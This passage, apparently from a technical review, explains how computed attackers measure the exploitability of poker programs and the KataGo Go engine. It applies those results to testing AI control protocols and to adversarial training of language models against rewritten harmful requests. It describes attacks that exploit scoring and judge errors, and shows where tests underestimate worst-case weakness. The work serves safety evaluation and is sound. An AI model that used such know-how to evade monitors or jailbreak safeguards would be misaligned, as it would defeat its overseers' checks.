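LBR makes crude assumptions about the rest of the hand, but they can't make the program look more exploitable than it is because, as with an approximate oracle, no attacker that follows the rules can win more on average than the best possible attacker. The players take turns in each seat, so the value of the game is zero, and the worst-case loss $W(x)$ is also the program's exploitability. If an attacker wins three chips per hand on average, the worst-case loss is at least three. This bound applies to the attacker's true average, so a tester who estimates it from a finite number of hands has to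 subtract a margin for luck.

An attacker that loses to a strategy gives no useful lower bound on that strategy's worst-case loss, which is always at least zero. Adding more attackers and keeping the highest result can raise the bound but never lower it.

The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the worst case only if it obeys the rules. An attacker that could see the program's cards might win more than any real opponent could. Timbers and colleagues avoid this by having their attacker plan against hands sampled from the correct probabilities instead of the actual hand. A test of a control protocol would have the same problem if the simulated attacker could see the defender's secret random draw.

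### What local best response found

The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand apart. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.) The designers of all three grouped similar hands together, allowed only a few bet sizes, solved this simplified game with CFR, and translated the solution back to the real game.

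Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, and against two earlier programs called Hyperborean. They also tested Full Cards, a program that distinguishes every hand but plans for only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in. The table shows what LBR won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Fold or call only | Two bet sizes, from round 3 | 56 bet sizes, from round 1 | 56 bet sizes, from round 3 |
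|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

After allowing for luck, each of the four competition programs could lose over 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a worst-case opponent. Each would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand, which loses 750, the average of the big blind (1,000) and the small blind (500).

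The competition results had not shown how exploitable the programs were. Slumbot beat Act1 in their match, yet LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Most of the losses came from the programs' grouping of hands, since LBR won thousands using only bet sizes that the programs had almost always planned for. The CFR solutions were close to equilibrium in the simplified games but highly exploitable in the real one. A population of attackers and defenders is also a simplified game, and solving it well protects no better against attacks it leaves out.

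### Where local best response fails

The table also shows a weakness of LBR, which can win less when it is allowed to bet earlier. With 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won 619 from Hyperborean 2013. When it only checked or called for two rounds and then used the same sizes, it won 5,062. Lisý and Bowling attribute the difference to LBR's greedy play, in which it bets big before it has learned much about the other hand, or makes the program fold while the pot is still small.

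LBR also won more from the same program when it could only fold or call (1,048) than when it had 56 bet sizes from the start (619). A true best response can't do worse with more options, because it can ignore the extra ones. This gives developers an easy check on any computed attacker. If its success rate falls after it gains new options, the drop comes from a flaw in the search, not an improvement in the protocol.

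The results for Full Cards show how misleading a failed attack can be. LBR lost 536 per hand when it could use only the two bet sizes the program's strategy covered. A true best response can still be computed in that restricted game, and it wins 90, so LBR had missed a real weakness. The program was much weaker against bet sizes its strategy didn't cover, and LBR won 2,403 once it could use 56 sizes in the last two rounds.

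This makes later results harder to interpret. DeepStack, the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, re-solves the part of the game it is in at every decision instead of translating a stored solution. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that LBR lost over 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the program, and leaves open whether the program was much less exploitable or LBR didn't look far enough ahead. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) lists four versions of the test, including two with 56 bet sizes in some rounds, and LBR lost between 383 and 775 thousandths per hand in all of them. That rules out the particular weakness Full Cards had. But LBR had already lost to one exploitable program, so its losses to DeepStack put no upper limit on how much a better attacker could win.

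One remedy is to look further ahead. The attacker in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) computes the best reply to the program's known strategy over a limited number of moves, and estimates the result beyond that point as if both sides played an equilibrium. It outperformed LBR in poker, but still misses some opportunities because the estimate assumes the program will stop making mistakes once the lookahead ends.

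### Attackers that learn

LBR relies on knowledge of poker, such as how to calculate the chance of holding the better hand. Timbers and colleagues wanted an attacker that would work in almost any two-player zero-sum game. Their attacker combines reinforcement learning with a tree search like that of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. A neural network suggests moves and predicts results, the search tries out sequences of moves, and the network learns from what the search finds.

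They tested it where the exact answer was known. The table gives the share of the exact figure that each attacker found, where that figure is the sum of the two players' shortfalls:

| Game and opponent | Learned attacker | LBR |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, random player | 94% | not tested |
| Liar's Dice, trained player | 97% | not tested |
| Leduc, random player | 86% | not tested |
| Leduc, trained player | 93% | not tested |
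| Simplified hold'em, always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Simplified hold'em, always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Simplified hold'em, random player | 98.9% | 64.6% |

LBR does well against the player who always calls because that player behaves exactly as LBR assumes everyone will. To get the most from a random player, an attacker has to plan several moves ahead, which LBR can't do. The two attackers are weak against different players, so a tester who ran both and kept the higher result would have found at least 98.9 percent of the exact figure in all three hold'em tests. This is a good reason to test a control protocol with attackers from several search methods, and not only with more runs of one.

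Training an attacker takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised processors for a day.

In chess, the learned attacker beat an early version of a program that the researchers had trained themselves, but failed against every version with at least twice as much training. They think it never won a game against these versions, and so had no reward to learn from. The program was still far from unbeatable, since even with its full search it couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. An attacker trained against a control protocol could fail in the same way if it is rewarded only for undetected harm and its early attempts never succeed. The measured loss would then be zero whether the protocol was nearly perfect or just too hard for an attacker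 that has just started training.

### What newer tests add

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly to play a small version of Liar's Poker, a game of bluffing about players' secret digits, and then trained attackers against saved copies of Solly. In the three-player game, where an attacker could average at most 2 units per round, attackers won about 1.0 against a copy saved early in training and about 0.25 against later ones. An attacker network with layers four times as large did no better, so network size was probably not the limit. The researchers still call their figure a lower bound because an ideal attacker might win more.

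In the two-player game, the attacker, which was trained specifically against Solly, won 12 dollars per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Experienced human players won 4 dollars per 100 hands, with a standard error of 10, but they played too few hands to show that they could beat Solly. Two OpenAI language models lost to it.

For full no-limit hold'em, Kubíček and colleagues still use LBR. Their program was about level with the current version of Slumbot over 900,000 hands, and LBR lost about 1.623 big blinds per hand to it. LBR had won up to 4.020 big blinds per hand from the 2016 Slumbot, so the new program probably lacks the weaknesses that LBR is good at finding. Nobody knows how much a true best response would win against it. In some of their smaller games, the researchers trained attackers by reinforcement learning and got negative values for exploitability. True exploitability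 is never negative, so these attackers were clearly not best responses. A small positive value could be just as inaccurate, but the error would be harder to notice.

Other researchers measure exploitability only in small games and rely on match results in large ones. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker, but compares hold'em programs by their results against one fixed opponent. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) reports exploitability only for games small enough to calculate it, and win rates for larger games such as Battleship.

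Match results can miss serious weaknesses even when the opponent is excellent. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) test language models at no-limit hold'em against a program that plays close to an equilibrium. Their benchmark detects actions that a perfect player would never choose, but not good actions chosen with the wrong frequencies. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who always throws rock breaks even on average against an opponent who throws at random, but loses every time to one who notices the habit. The best model lost 0.16 big blinds per hand, but they think the models are probably highly exploitable because they randomise too little.

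Like a near-equilibrium poker program, the attacker mixture from a finished population can miss an opponent's weaknesses, so it is a poor test of any defender except the one it was computed with. If the developer changes the defender's probabilities, even slightly, they need to compute a new attacker.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) shows how much failing to randomise can matter. It applies LBR to competitive Pokémon, where both players choose their moves at the same time. Payoffs run from −1 to 1. When the program picked its moves at random with the probabilities it had calculated, the attacker gained 0.0004 per decision. When it always played its most probable move, the attacker gained 0.117, nearly 300 times as much. The attacker worked inside the program's own simplified model of each turn, and *PokaiTrainer* notes that the measurement does not bound the effect of anything that model leaves out.

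### Calibrating an attacker

A tester can find out how good an attacker is by trying it on defenders whose weaknesses are already known. Lisý and Bowling did this with the player who always calls. The best reply is to wait until all the cards are out and go all-in whenever the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half of all hands, and the attacker wins three quarters of those bets and loses one quarter. With 200 big blinds at stake, the average gain is

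$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \left( \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4} \right) \times 200 = 50$$

big blinds per hand. LBR won 34 when it could bet from the first round, 49 when it waited until the third, and the full 50 when it waited until the last. The comparison revealed the greed problem and suggested how to reduce it.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) divides a program's winnings by the most that any player could win from the same opponent, so that results can be compared across very weak and fairly strong opponents. It also keeps some opponents out of training to test whether the program has learned more than how to beat the ones it trained against. A developer could do the same with small monitoring games that have exact solutions, and report what share of the worst-case loss the attacker caused in each.

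This share is an unreliable correction factor because it depends heavily on the defender. Suppose an attacker that found between 69 and 99 percent of the known weaknesses then caused a loss of 0.10 in a game with value zero. Dividing by those shares would suggest a true worst-case loss between about 0.10 and 0.145, but only if the attacker found a similar share of the new defender's weakness. Success against crude defenders is weak evidence of success against careful ones. LBR found 98 percent of the weakness of the player who always calls, then lost 536 to Full Cards when a best response would have won 90.

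The calibration set should therefore include defenders with subtle weaknesses. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds some for Leduc poker by slightly changing an equilibrium strategy at every decision. A best response wins between 0.20 and 1.84 chips per hand from these opponents, although none makes a large blunder that an attacker could look for. The method gets less informative as the defender improves. *AlphaExploitem* leaves out one opponent because even a perfect attacker would win only about 0.001 big blinds per hand from it, so random error would make the ratio unreliable.

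In a game too large to solve, a developer can still plant a weakness in a test copy of the protocol and see whether the attacker finds it. The copy's worst-case loss is at least the harm an attacker could cause by exploiting that weakness. If the attacker causes less harm than this, by more than chance would explain, it isn't good enough to support a safety claim about the real protocol. If it causes at least this much, it has passed a test on one kind of weakness, which the developer already knew how to describe.

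## Does repeated attack and defence produce a defender that holds?

In the poker tests, the defender stayed the same while researchers looked for its weaknesses. A developer would want to fix each weakness and attack again. Researchers did this for nine rounds with a Go program far stronger than any human, and it still lost to new attackers.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest public Go program when this work began, chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

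In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see its weights. The attacker started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. This helps avoid the lack of reward that probably stalled the chess attacker of Timbers and colleagues.

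An early attacker, trained with 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo, won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious weakness. The new attacker sets up a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds and captures the ring. Trained with less than 14 percent as much compute as KataGo, it won over 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting, and still won 72 percent at ten million visits.

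The attacker beats KataGo but plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues had found that such cycles get rarer among stronger strategies, but a very strong program can evidently still be part of one if its opponent specialises in beating it.

Amateurs beat the ring attack by capturing the small inner group before the attacker captures the ring. A good defence therefore exists, and the question is whether a program can learn it through training.

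KataGo's developer was the first to try a defence, and from December 2022 started a small share of the program's training games (initially 0.08 percent) from hand-written positions containing such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found two new attackers that beat it. One won 91 percent of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The other used a new version of the ring and won 65 percent at 4,096 visits. The developer added positions from both attackers to the training games, and their win rates at the same settings fell to 0 and 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 75 percent at 4,096 visits.

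### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also automated the process, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original ring attacker. In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They chose this mixture because, in early trials, too many games against the attacker often weakened the defender's ordinary play. When the defender stopped improving, they froze it and trained a new attacker against it, starting from the previous one.

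At 256 visits, each defender soon beat the attacker it was training against in more than 95 percent of games. The final defender also beat all eight attackers from earlier rounds, so the process did not cycle the way training against the latest opponent does in rock-paper-scissors. The defender's training data still included games from every round, which probably helped it retain its defences against the earlier attacks.

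However, the ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59 percent of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits, the highest setting, it still won 42 percent.

This attacker used 26 percent as much compute as the defender. The defender's total includes KataGo's original training and the earlier attackers, and the attacker's total includes all of its predecessors. Once the earlier attackers existed, breaking the final defender took only the ninth round of attack, which used 1,005 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 3.6 percent of the defender's total.

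All nine attackers captured rings. Their attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it, but these differences matter little to a human player. Each defender learned to handle the variations it had seen without learning the general rule that would have protected it from the next variation.

A different network design did not help either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. An attacker adapted to this program won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original ring attacker, which had never played against the new program, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

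### Three defenders that only looked robust

The attackers did not improve steadily from round to round. During each attacker's training, the researchers increased the defender's search when the attacker won often enough, so the last column of this table shows roughly how far each attacker got:

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the attacker trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
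| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attacker did especially poorly against its defender at 16 visits or more. Someone who saw only these results could have concluded that the defence was starting to hold.

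Tseng and colleagues think the attackers were at fault, and guess that all three got stuck in local minima, which means they kept refining an attack that worked a little when a very different attack would have worked much better. The main evidence is that the ninth attacker beat every earlier defender, including these three, even at 4,096 visits, so these defenders already had weaknesses that their attackers had missed.

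The evidence is not conclusive. The sixth and eighth attackers trained for a relatively short time, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the fifth attacker used almost twice as much compute as the second and got only to 32 visits, while the second got to 1,024. The three defenders may have been harder to learn to attack, since the attacker's win rate rose more slowly against them than it did in round 9.

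A stuck attacker in round 5, 6 or 8 could have made double oracle stop too early, leaving the developer with a defender that a later attacker would beat. The next defender also learns little from a stuck attacker.

Testing every attacker against every defender helps to catch the mistake. If the fifth defender resists the fifth attacker but loses to the ninth, the fifth attacker was too weak. These extra games take little compute compared with training. The check depends on later attackers, though, so a developer who stops after a round with few successful attacks never trains the attacker that would have exposed the mistake. *CHASE* (2026), which alternates attack and defence on a language model for three rounds, treats shrinking improvements in the defender as a sign of convergence. The Go results suggest waiting longer before drawing that conclusion.

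Over the nine rounds, attack took 5,114 GPU-days and defence took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. Tseng and colleagues call the attack the bottleneck. Fixing a known weakness took comparatively little compute, so giving defence more would not have helped much without more attacks to train on.

### What fresh attackers found

A fresh attacker is one trained separately, after the defender is finished. Testing the defender against it shows whether the defender has learned to resist attacks in general or only the attackers it trained against. Tseng and colleagues trained two fresh attackers, neither of which had played against any of the first eight defenders.

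One new attacker started from an early, barely trained version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered rings. It used less than 5 percent as much compute as the final defender and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. After 500 GPU-days, it was already winning over 60 percent at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. At these settings, nine rounds of defence had not made the program any harder to attack. The new attacker also developed a ring attack independently, so the defenders had not learned to stop even the general type of attack they had trained against throughout.

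With more search, at 4,096 visits, the same attacker won only 4 percent of games, and its training had stopped making progress. The other fresh attacker, which started from the fully trained ring attacker, won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

Using only these two attackers, the researchers would have concluded that the final defender lost about one game in twenty at 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker won 59 percent of its games at that setting. Fresh attackers can miss weaknesses that an attacker with a long training history finds. As in poker, a developer should run both kinds and report the strongest attacker's result.

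It is hard to tell from a training curve whether an attacker has stopped improving. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against a deep search. Tseng and colleagues could not say whether the first of their fresh attackers would have made a similar jump with more training.

The starting point seems to matter too. The ninth attacker and both fresh ones had trained against a defender using at most 512 visits, but only the ninth did well at higher visit counts. The researchers suggest that its starting point or its larger training budget may explain this, but no single explanation fits all their attackers. When they started an attacker from a copy of KataGo, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps. So several fresh attackers with different starting points are a better test than several with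 the same one.

Attackers can also exploit the test instead of the defender. While training the attacker that makes KataGo give away stones, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was dragging many games out to the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. The attacker could have won this way from positions it would have lost if play had continued. When the researchers counted such games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 percent, and a larger penalty reduced it to zero. Evaluators testing a control protocol need to check that the recorded successes are undetected harm and not scoring errors.

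### Does a league of opponents do better?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused KataGo's weakness, because a program whose only opponent is a copy of itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. Their nine rounds added only a single series of attackers, each developed from the previous one. A broader population would give the defender more varied opponents.

The best-known example is AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies and fight with limited information about each other. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced that the program had reached the game's top league. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained it with a league of three types of agent:

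- Main agents are the ones the researchers want to make strong. They play 35 percent of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents. They restart from a network trained to imitate humans once they beat all the main agents in over 70 percent of games, or when their time runs out.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

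Main agents meet difficult past opponents more often. If an agent beats opponent $B$ with probability $w_B$, the league chooses $B$ with a probability proportional to

$$(1 - w_B)^p ,$$

where $p$ is a positive number that sets how strongly to favour hard opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90 percent of the time. This brings training closer to minimising the worst-case loss than a uniform average would. It is also the opposite of rectified Nash, which trains against opponents the agent already beats.

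The full league trained three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters for 44 days, and saved almost 900 versions of them as opponents. In smaller experiments by Vinyals and colleagues, main agents trained without exploiters had an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

The exploiters clearly made the main agents better players, but it is less certain that the main agents became hard to exploit. AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of ranked human players while playing under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that this evaluation does not measure how well opponents could exploit it over repeated games. However, they report that the main exploiters did worse as training went on, and take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust.

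The stuck Go attackers suggest another possible reading, that the main exploiters may have fallen behind while the main agents still had weaknesses, because the exploiters kept restarting and the main agents never did. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt the league with less hardware, and a single exploiter training period of the original length took more than ten days. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave each exploiter a specific goal and reports that these exploiters were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses. The original exploiters were therefore probably a fairly weak test of the main agents.

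Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, tested leagues and PSRO directly with fresh attackers. They trained agents to play the fighting game Street Fighter II with the same character on both sides, froze the agents with the highest ratings, and trained a new attacker against each until it stopped improving. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for agents playing on the left of the screen and the second for agents on the right:

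| Training method | Elo rating | Games won by a fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two agents learning together | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |

On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points higher than the agent trained with a single partner, but fresh attackers beat it almost as often as they beat the other agent. Many of the differences in the last column are no larger than the variation between training runs. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tricks, such as a defensive crouch and well-timed low kicks.

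The experiment shows that a population can greatly improve an agent's rating while leaving its worst-case result almost unchanged. It doesn't show what a league could achieve with as much compute as AlphaStar had, because these agents were far from the best possible players. The game's built-in opponents, rated 1,395 and 1,541, beat most of them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the figures for the league and PSRO.

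### How much protection does a larger population buy?

The pattern seen in Go had appeared earlier in a simulated game in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes an attacker that won 87 percent of its matches in this game. After the defender trained against this attacker, the attacker's win rate fell to about 10 percent, but new attackers trained against the hardened defender won at least as often as the original had at first.

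In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether more opponents would prevent this. They trained a defender against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They then froze the defender, trained new attackers against it, and measured how long the attackers needed to outperform it.

One test used the laser-tag game from the original PSRO experiments. Defenders trained by self-play for 25 million steps, and new attackers needed fewer than 15 million on average to outperform them. When defenders trained against a population of 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as long. But training that population took 81 times as much compute as self-play, and each further increase in population size helped less.

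Population training only delayed the attackers. Attackers that kept training eventually outperformed the population-trained defenders on average, while their average results against self-play defenders got worse. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against a self-play defender was less stable. Some self-play defenders were hard to attack and others were not, while the population-trained defenders varied less. A developer who trains only one defender may value that consistency.

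In the other test, one player tries to work out from its opponent's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. The population helped much more here, and two opponents protected the defender about as well as sixteen. Attackers had to train at least as long as the defender to outperform it. Czempin and Gleave think the game has a handful of broad strategies, so a few opponents can cover them. Nobody knows how many different kinds of attack a control protocol faces, but the population size it needs may depend on that number.

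*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) found more encouraging results for simulated robots, which coped better with unfamiliar conditions after training against three or five adversaries than after training against one. The researchers tested the trained robots by changing the physics of the simulation rather than by training new adversaries against them. This was an easier test because changed physics does not adapt to the defender.

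An attacker also needs access to the defender to practise. Czempin and Gleave point out that a defender can sometimes restrict this access, for instance by limiting how often anyone can query it, and that delaying an attacker is then useful even if the attacker would eventually win. The Go attackers could query a frozen copy of the program as often as they liked. An AI system under a control protocol might have few chances to practise, but this is only limited reassurance, because human experts learned to carry out the ring attack after studying the attacker's games.

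### Would PSRO have saved the Go program?

Tseng and colleagues name PSRO as a possible remedy but did not test it. Two of its benefits would not have helped. PSRO's final defender is a mixture of defenders, but the ninth Go attacker beat the last defender and all the earlier ones, so choosing among them at random would not have stopped it. Keeping a population also helps defenders retain their defences against old attacks, but these defenders already did.

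PSRO could help if it produced more varied attackers, but that would take a lot of compute. Training five attackers in every round, with the same average compute for each, would have taken about 25,600 GPU-days, more than the 21,681 that the researchers estimate for KataGo's original training. If all five discovered rings, they would also add less variety than five attackers with different strategies.

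Tseng and colleagues therefore also call for attack methods that need less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which, without training an attacker, searches for game situations where an agent makes mistakes. Variety among the defenders may also help. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language-model attackers trained against several defenders found more diverse attacks, while those trained alone against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

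## What happens when the attacker and defender are language models?

When the attacker and defender are language models, each move is a whole message, whereas a Go player chooses among at most 361 points. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows $10^{100}$ different messages of 20 fragments, so double oracle's guarantee of stopping once it has added every strategy is of no practical use. The rules of Go determine who won, but another model usually has to judge whether the defender's reply was harmful. Each new best response also takes a training run.

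Recent studies of such games also differ from a test of a control protocol because their defender is the model that answers requests, not a monitor watching a model that may itself be trying to cause harm. Researchers train this defender to resist attacks from outside, so the studies are better evidence about adversarial training than about any monitoring scheme.

Most of this work uses a similar game. The attacker receives a request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it without changing its purpose. The defender sees only the rewritten version. It should answer if the request is harmless and decline if it is harmful.

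### A judge that makes mistakes

Suppose an attack causes harm with probability $p$. The judge recognises real harm with probability $s$, and wrongly sees harm in a harmless reply with probability $f$. The measured success rate is then

$$sp + f(1-p) .$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$, a weak defender with $p = 0.3$ has a measured rate of 0.284, which is close to the true rate. A strong defender with $p = 0.01$ has a measured rate of about 0.029, nearly three times its true rate. More runs reduce only random error, so the judge's mistakes still carry over into the payoff table.

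Training can make this worse because it rewards a player for the judge's mistakes as well as for real successes. *GPT-Red* reports that attackers often exploited ambiguous instructions that led the automatic grader to record a failure.

One remedy is to have the judge compare two replies and pick the better one, which is easier than scoring each separately. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) takes this approach in its AdvGame method. When the researchers went back to separate scores, the success rate of attacks on the trained defender rose from 4.7 to 14.1 percent on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and from 8.5 to 30.8 percent on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. The rewards recorded during training had favored separate scores, because each kind of judge graded its own run.

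Differences in judging also make it hard to compare papers. Paulus and colleagues, Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, and La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, all started from the same public model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before any further training, they measured these success rates for attacks on it:

| Test set | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | La Malfa and colleagues |
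|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 70.1% | 89.7% |
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 36.5% | 27.9% |

Paulus and colleagues changed the judge in a standard test suite and had it assess harm instead of refusal, while La Malfa and colleagues kept the suite's own settings. The gaps between the two papers' results are as large as some of the improvements from training, so only comparisons within a paper are safe.

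### Refusing everything

A defender that refuses every request does no harm, but it is useless. La Malfa and colleagues show that it can still be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the defender gets these rewards and the attacker gets the opposite:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | −1 | 1 |

If the attacker sends only harmful requests and the defender refuses everything, the defender gets 0. Answering the harmful requests would lower its payoff by 1, and changing its reply to harmless ones makes no difference because none arrive. The attacker can't reduce the defender's payoff below 0, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A defender that refuses only harmful requests is also at an equilibrium, with the same payoff. A developer therefore can't tell from convergence alone which of the two defenders they have.

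MAGIC, a method from Wen and colleagues, aims for a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect. The defender must give the best reply to every possible message, including messages the attacker never sends. In the example, this rules out refusing everything, because answering a harmless request is worth 1.

Wen and colleagues prove that the defender's replies at such an equilibrium are always safe, which they define as having a reward of at least zero. They assume that, for every message, some refusal or other fallback meets that threshold. At equilibrium the defender gives its best reply, whose reward must be at least as high as the fallback's.

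The proof assumes that the defender already gives the best reply to every message, which is what training an attacker is meant to test. It doesn't use the attacker, and it doesn't cover harm that the judge misses. Its assumption about refusals also depends on the reward settings. In MAGIC, refusing a harmless request earns a reward for safety and a penalty for over-refusal, so the total is non-negative only if the penalty is no larger than the reward. Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training the defender and the attacker in turn, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

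They also trained simpler versions of the defender. The table shows how each did on disguised requests from WildJailbreak:

| Defender | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Trained on plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Trained against a frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Trained with an attacker that had no preparation | 8.0% | 87.6% |
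| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The full method let through more attacks than any other trained defender, but it also answered more harmless requests. Ranking defenders by attack success alone would put it behind one that refused half of all harmless requests. That defender answered 99.6 percent of harmless requests in a separate test that did not disguise them, so the choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of attacks.

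Rewarding the defender for helpfulness can create a different loophole. If the attacker gets the opposite of the defender's reward, it wins whenever it makes the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. Paulus and colleagues therefore reward the attacker when the defender answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. This makes the game non-zero-sum, so the minimax theorem no longer links the attacker's best result to the defender's worst.

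They argue that the game still has a unique equilibrium. Both models pay a penalty for moving away from their starting versions. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of a reply $y$, $R(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best defender gives that reply with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta} .$$

A unique equilibrium does not guarantee safety, because this formula gives every reply that was possible at the start a nonzero probability. Suppose the only options are a safe reply and a harmful one, both equally likely at the start, and the safe one's reward is 0.3 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the experiments, the defender still gives the harmful reply about 5 percent of the time.

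The uniqueness argument also assumes that the probability of every reply can vary freely, which is not true of a neural network. It lets the best reply depend on the original request and on whether that request was harmful, but the trained defender sees only the rewritten message. If the same message could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses it for each. The argument requires that the defender's problem can be solved separately from the attacker's, and in this case it can't.

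### Results against unfamiliar attackers

AdvGame updates its attacker and defender together, while MAGIC freezes one as it trains the other. MAGIC's attacker must also first be trained on worked examples, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to act as an attacker. An AdvGame run used 16 high-end graphics processors for up to 48 hours. If each round of PSRO needed that much, 15 rounds would take 11,520 processor-hours, not counting the computation needed to fill in the payoff table.

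Both groups tested their defenders with automated attackers that had played no part in training. Two of these attackers write readable text. Another uses the defender's weights to search for text that need not make sense to a person. The table shows success rates on HarmBench requests before and after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Attacker | AdvGame, before and after | MAGIC, before and after |
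|---|---|---|
| Readable text, method A | 45.0% → 7.2% | 44.4% → 25.3% |
| Readable text, method B | 48.8% → 10.0% | 63.8% → 35.6% |
| Search using the weights | 61.6% → 25.3% | 43.9% → 11.3% |

These improvements are substantial, and AdvGame's are largest against attacks in readable text, which it targeted. But these attackers only search for messages that work on the finished defender. Unlike the later Go attackers, they do not train against it at length, and a new attacker that did might succeed more often.

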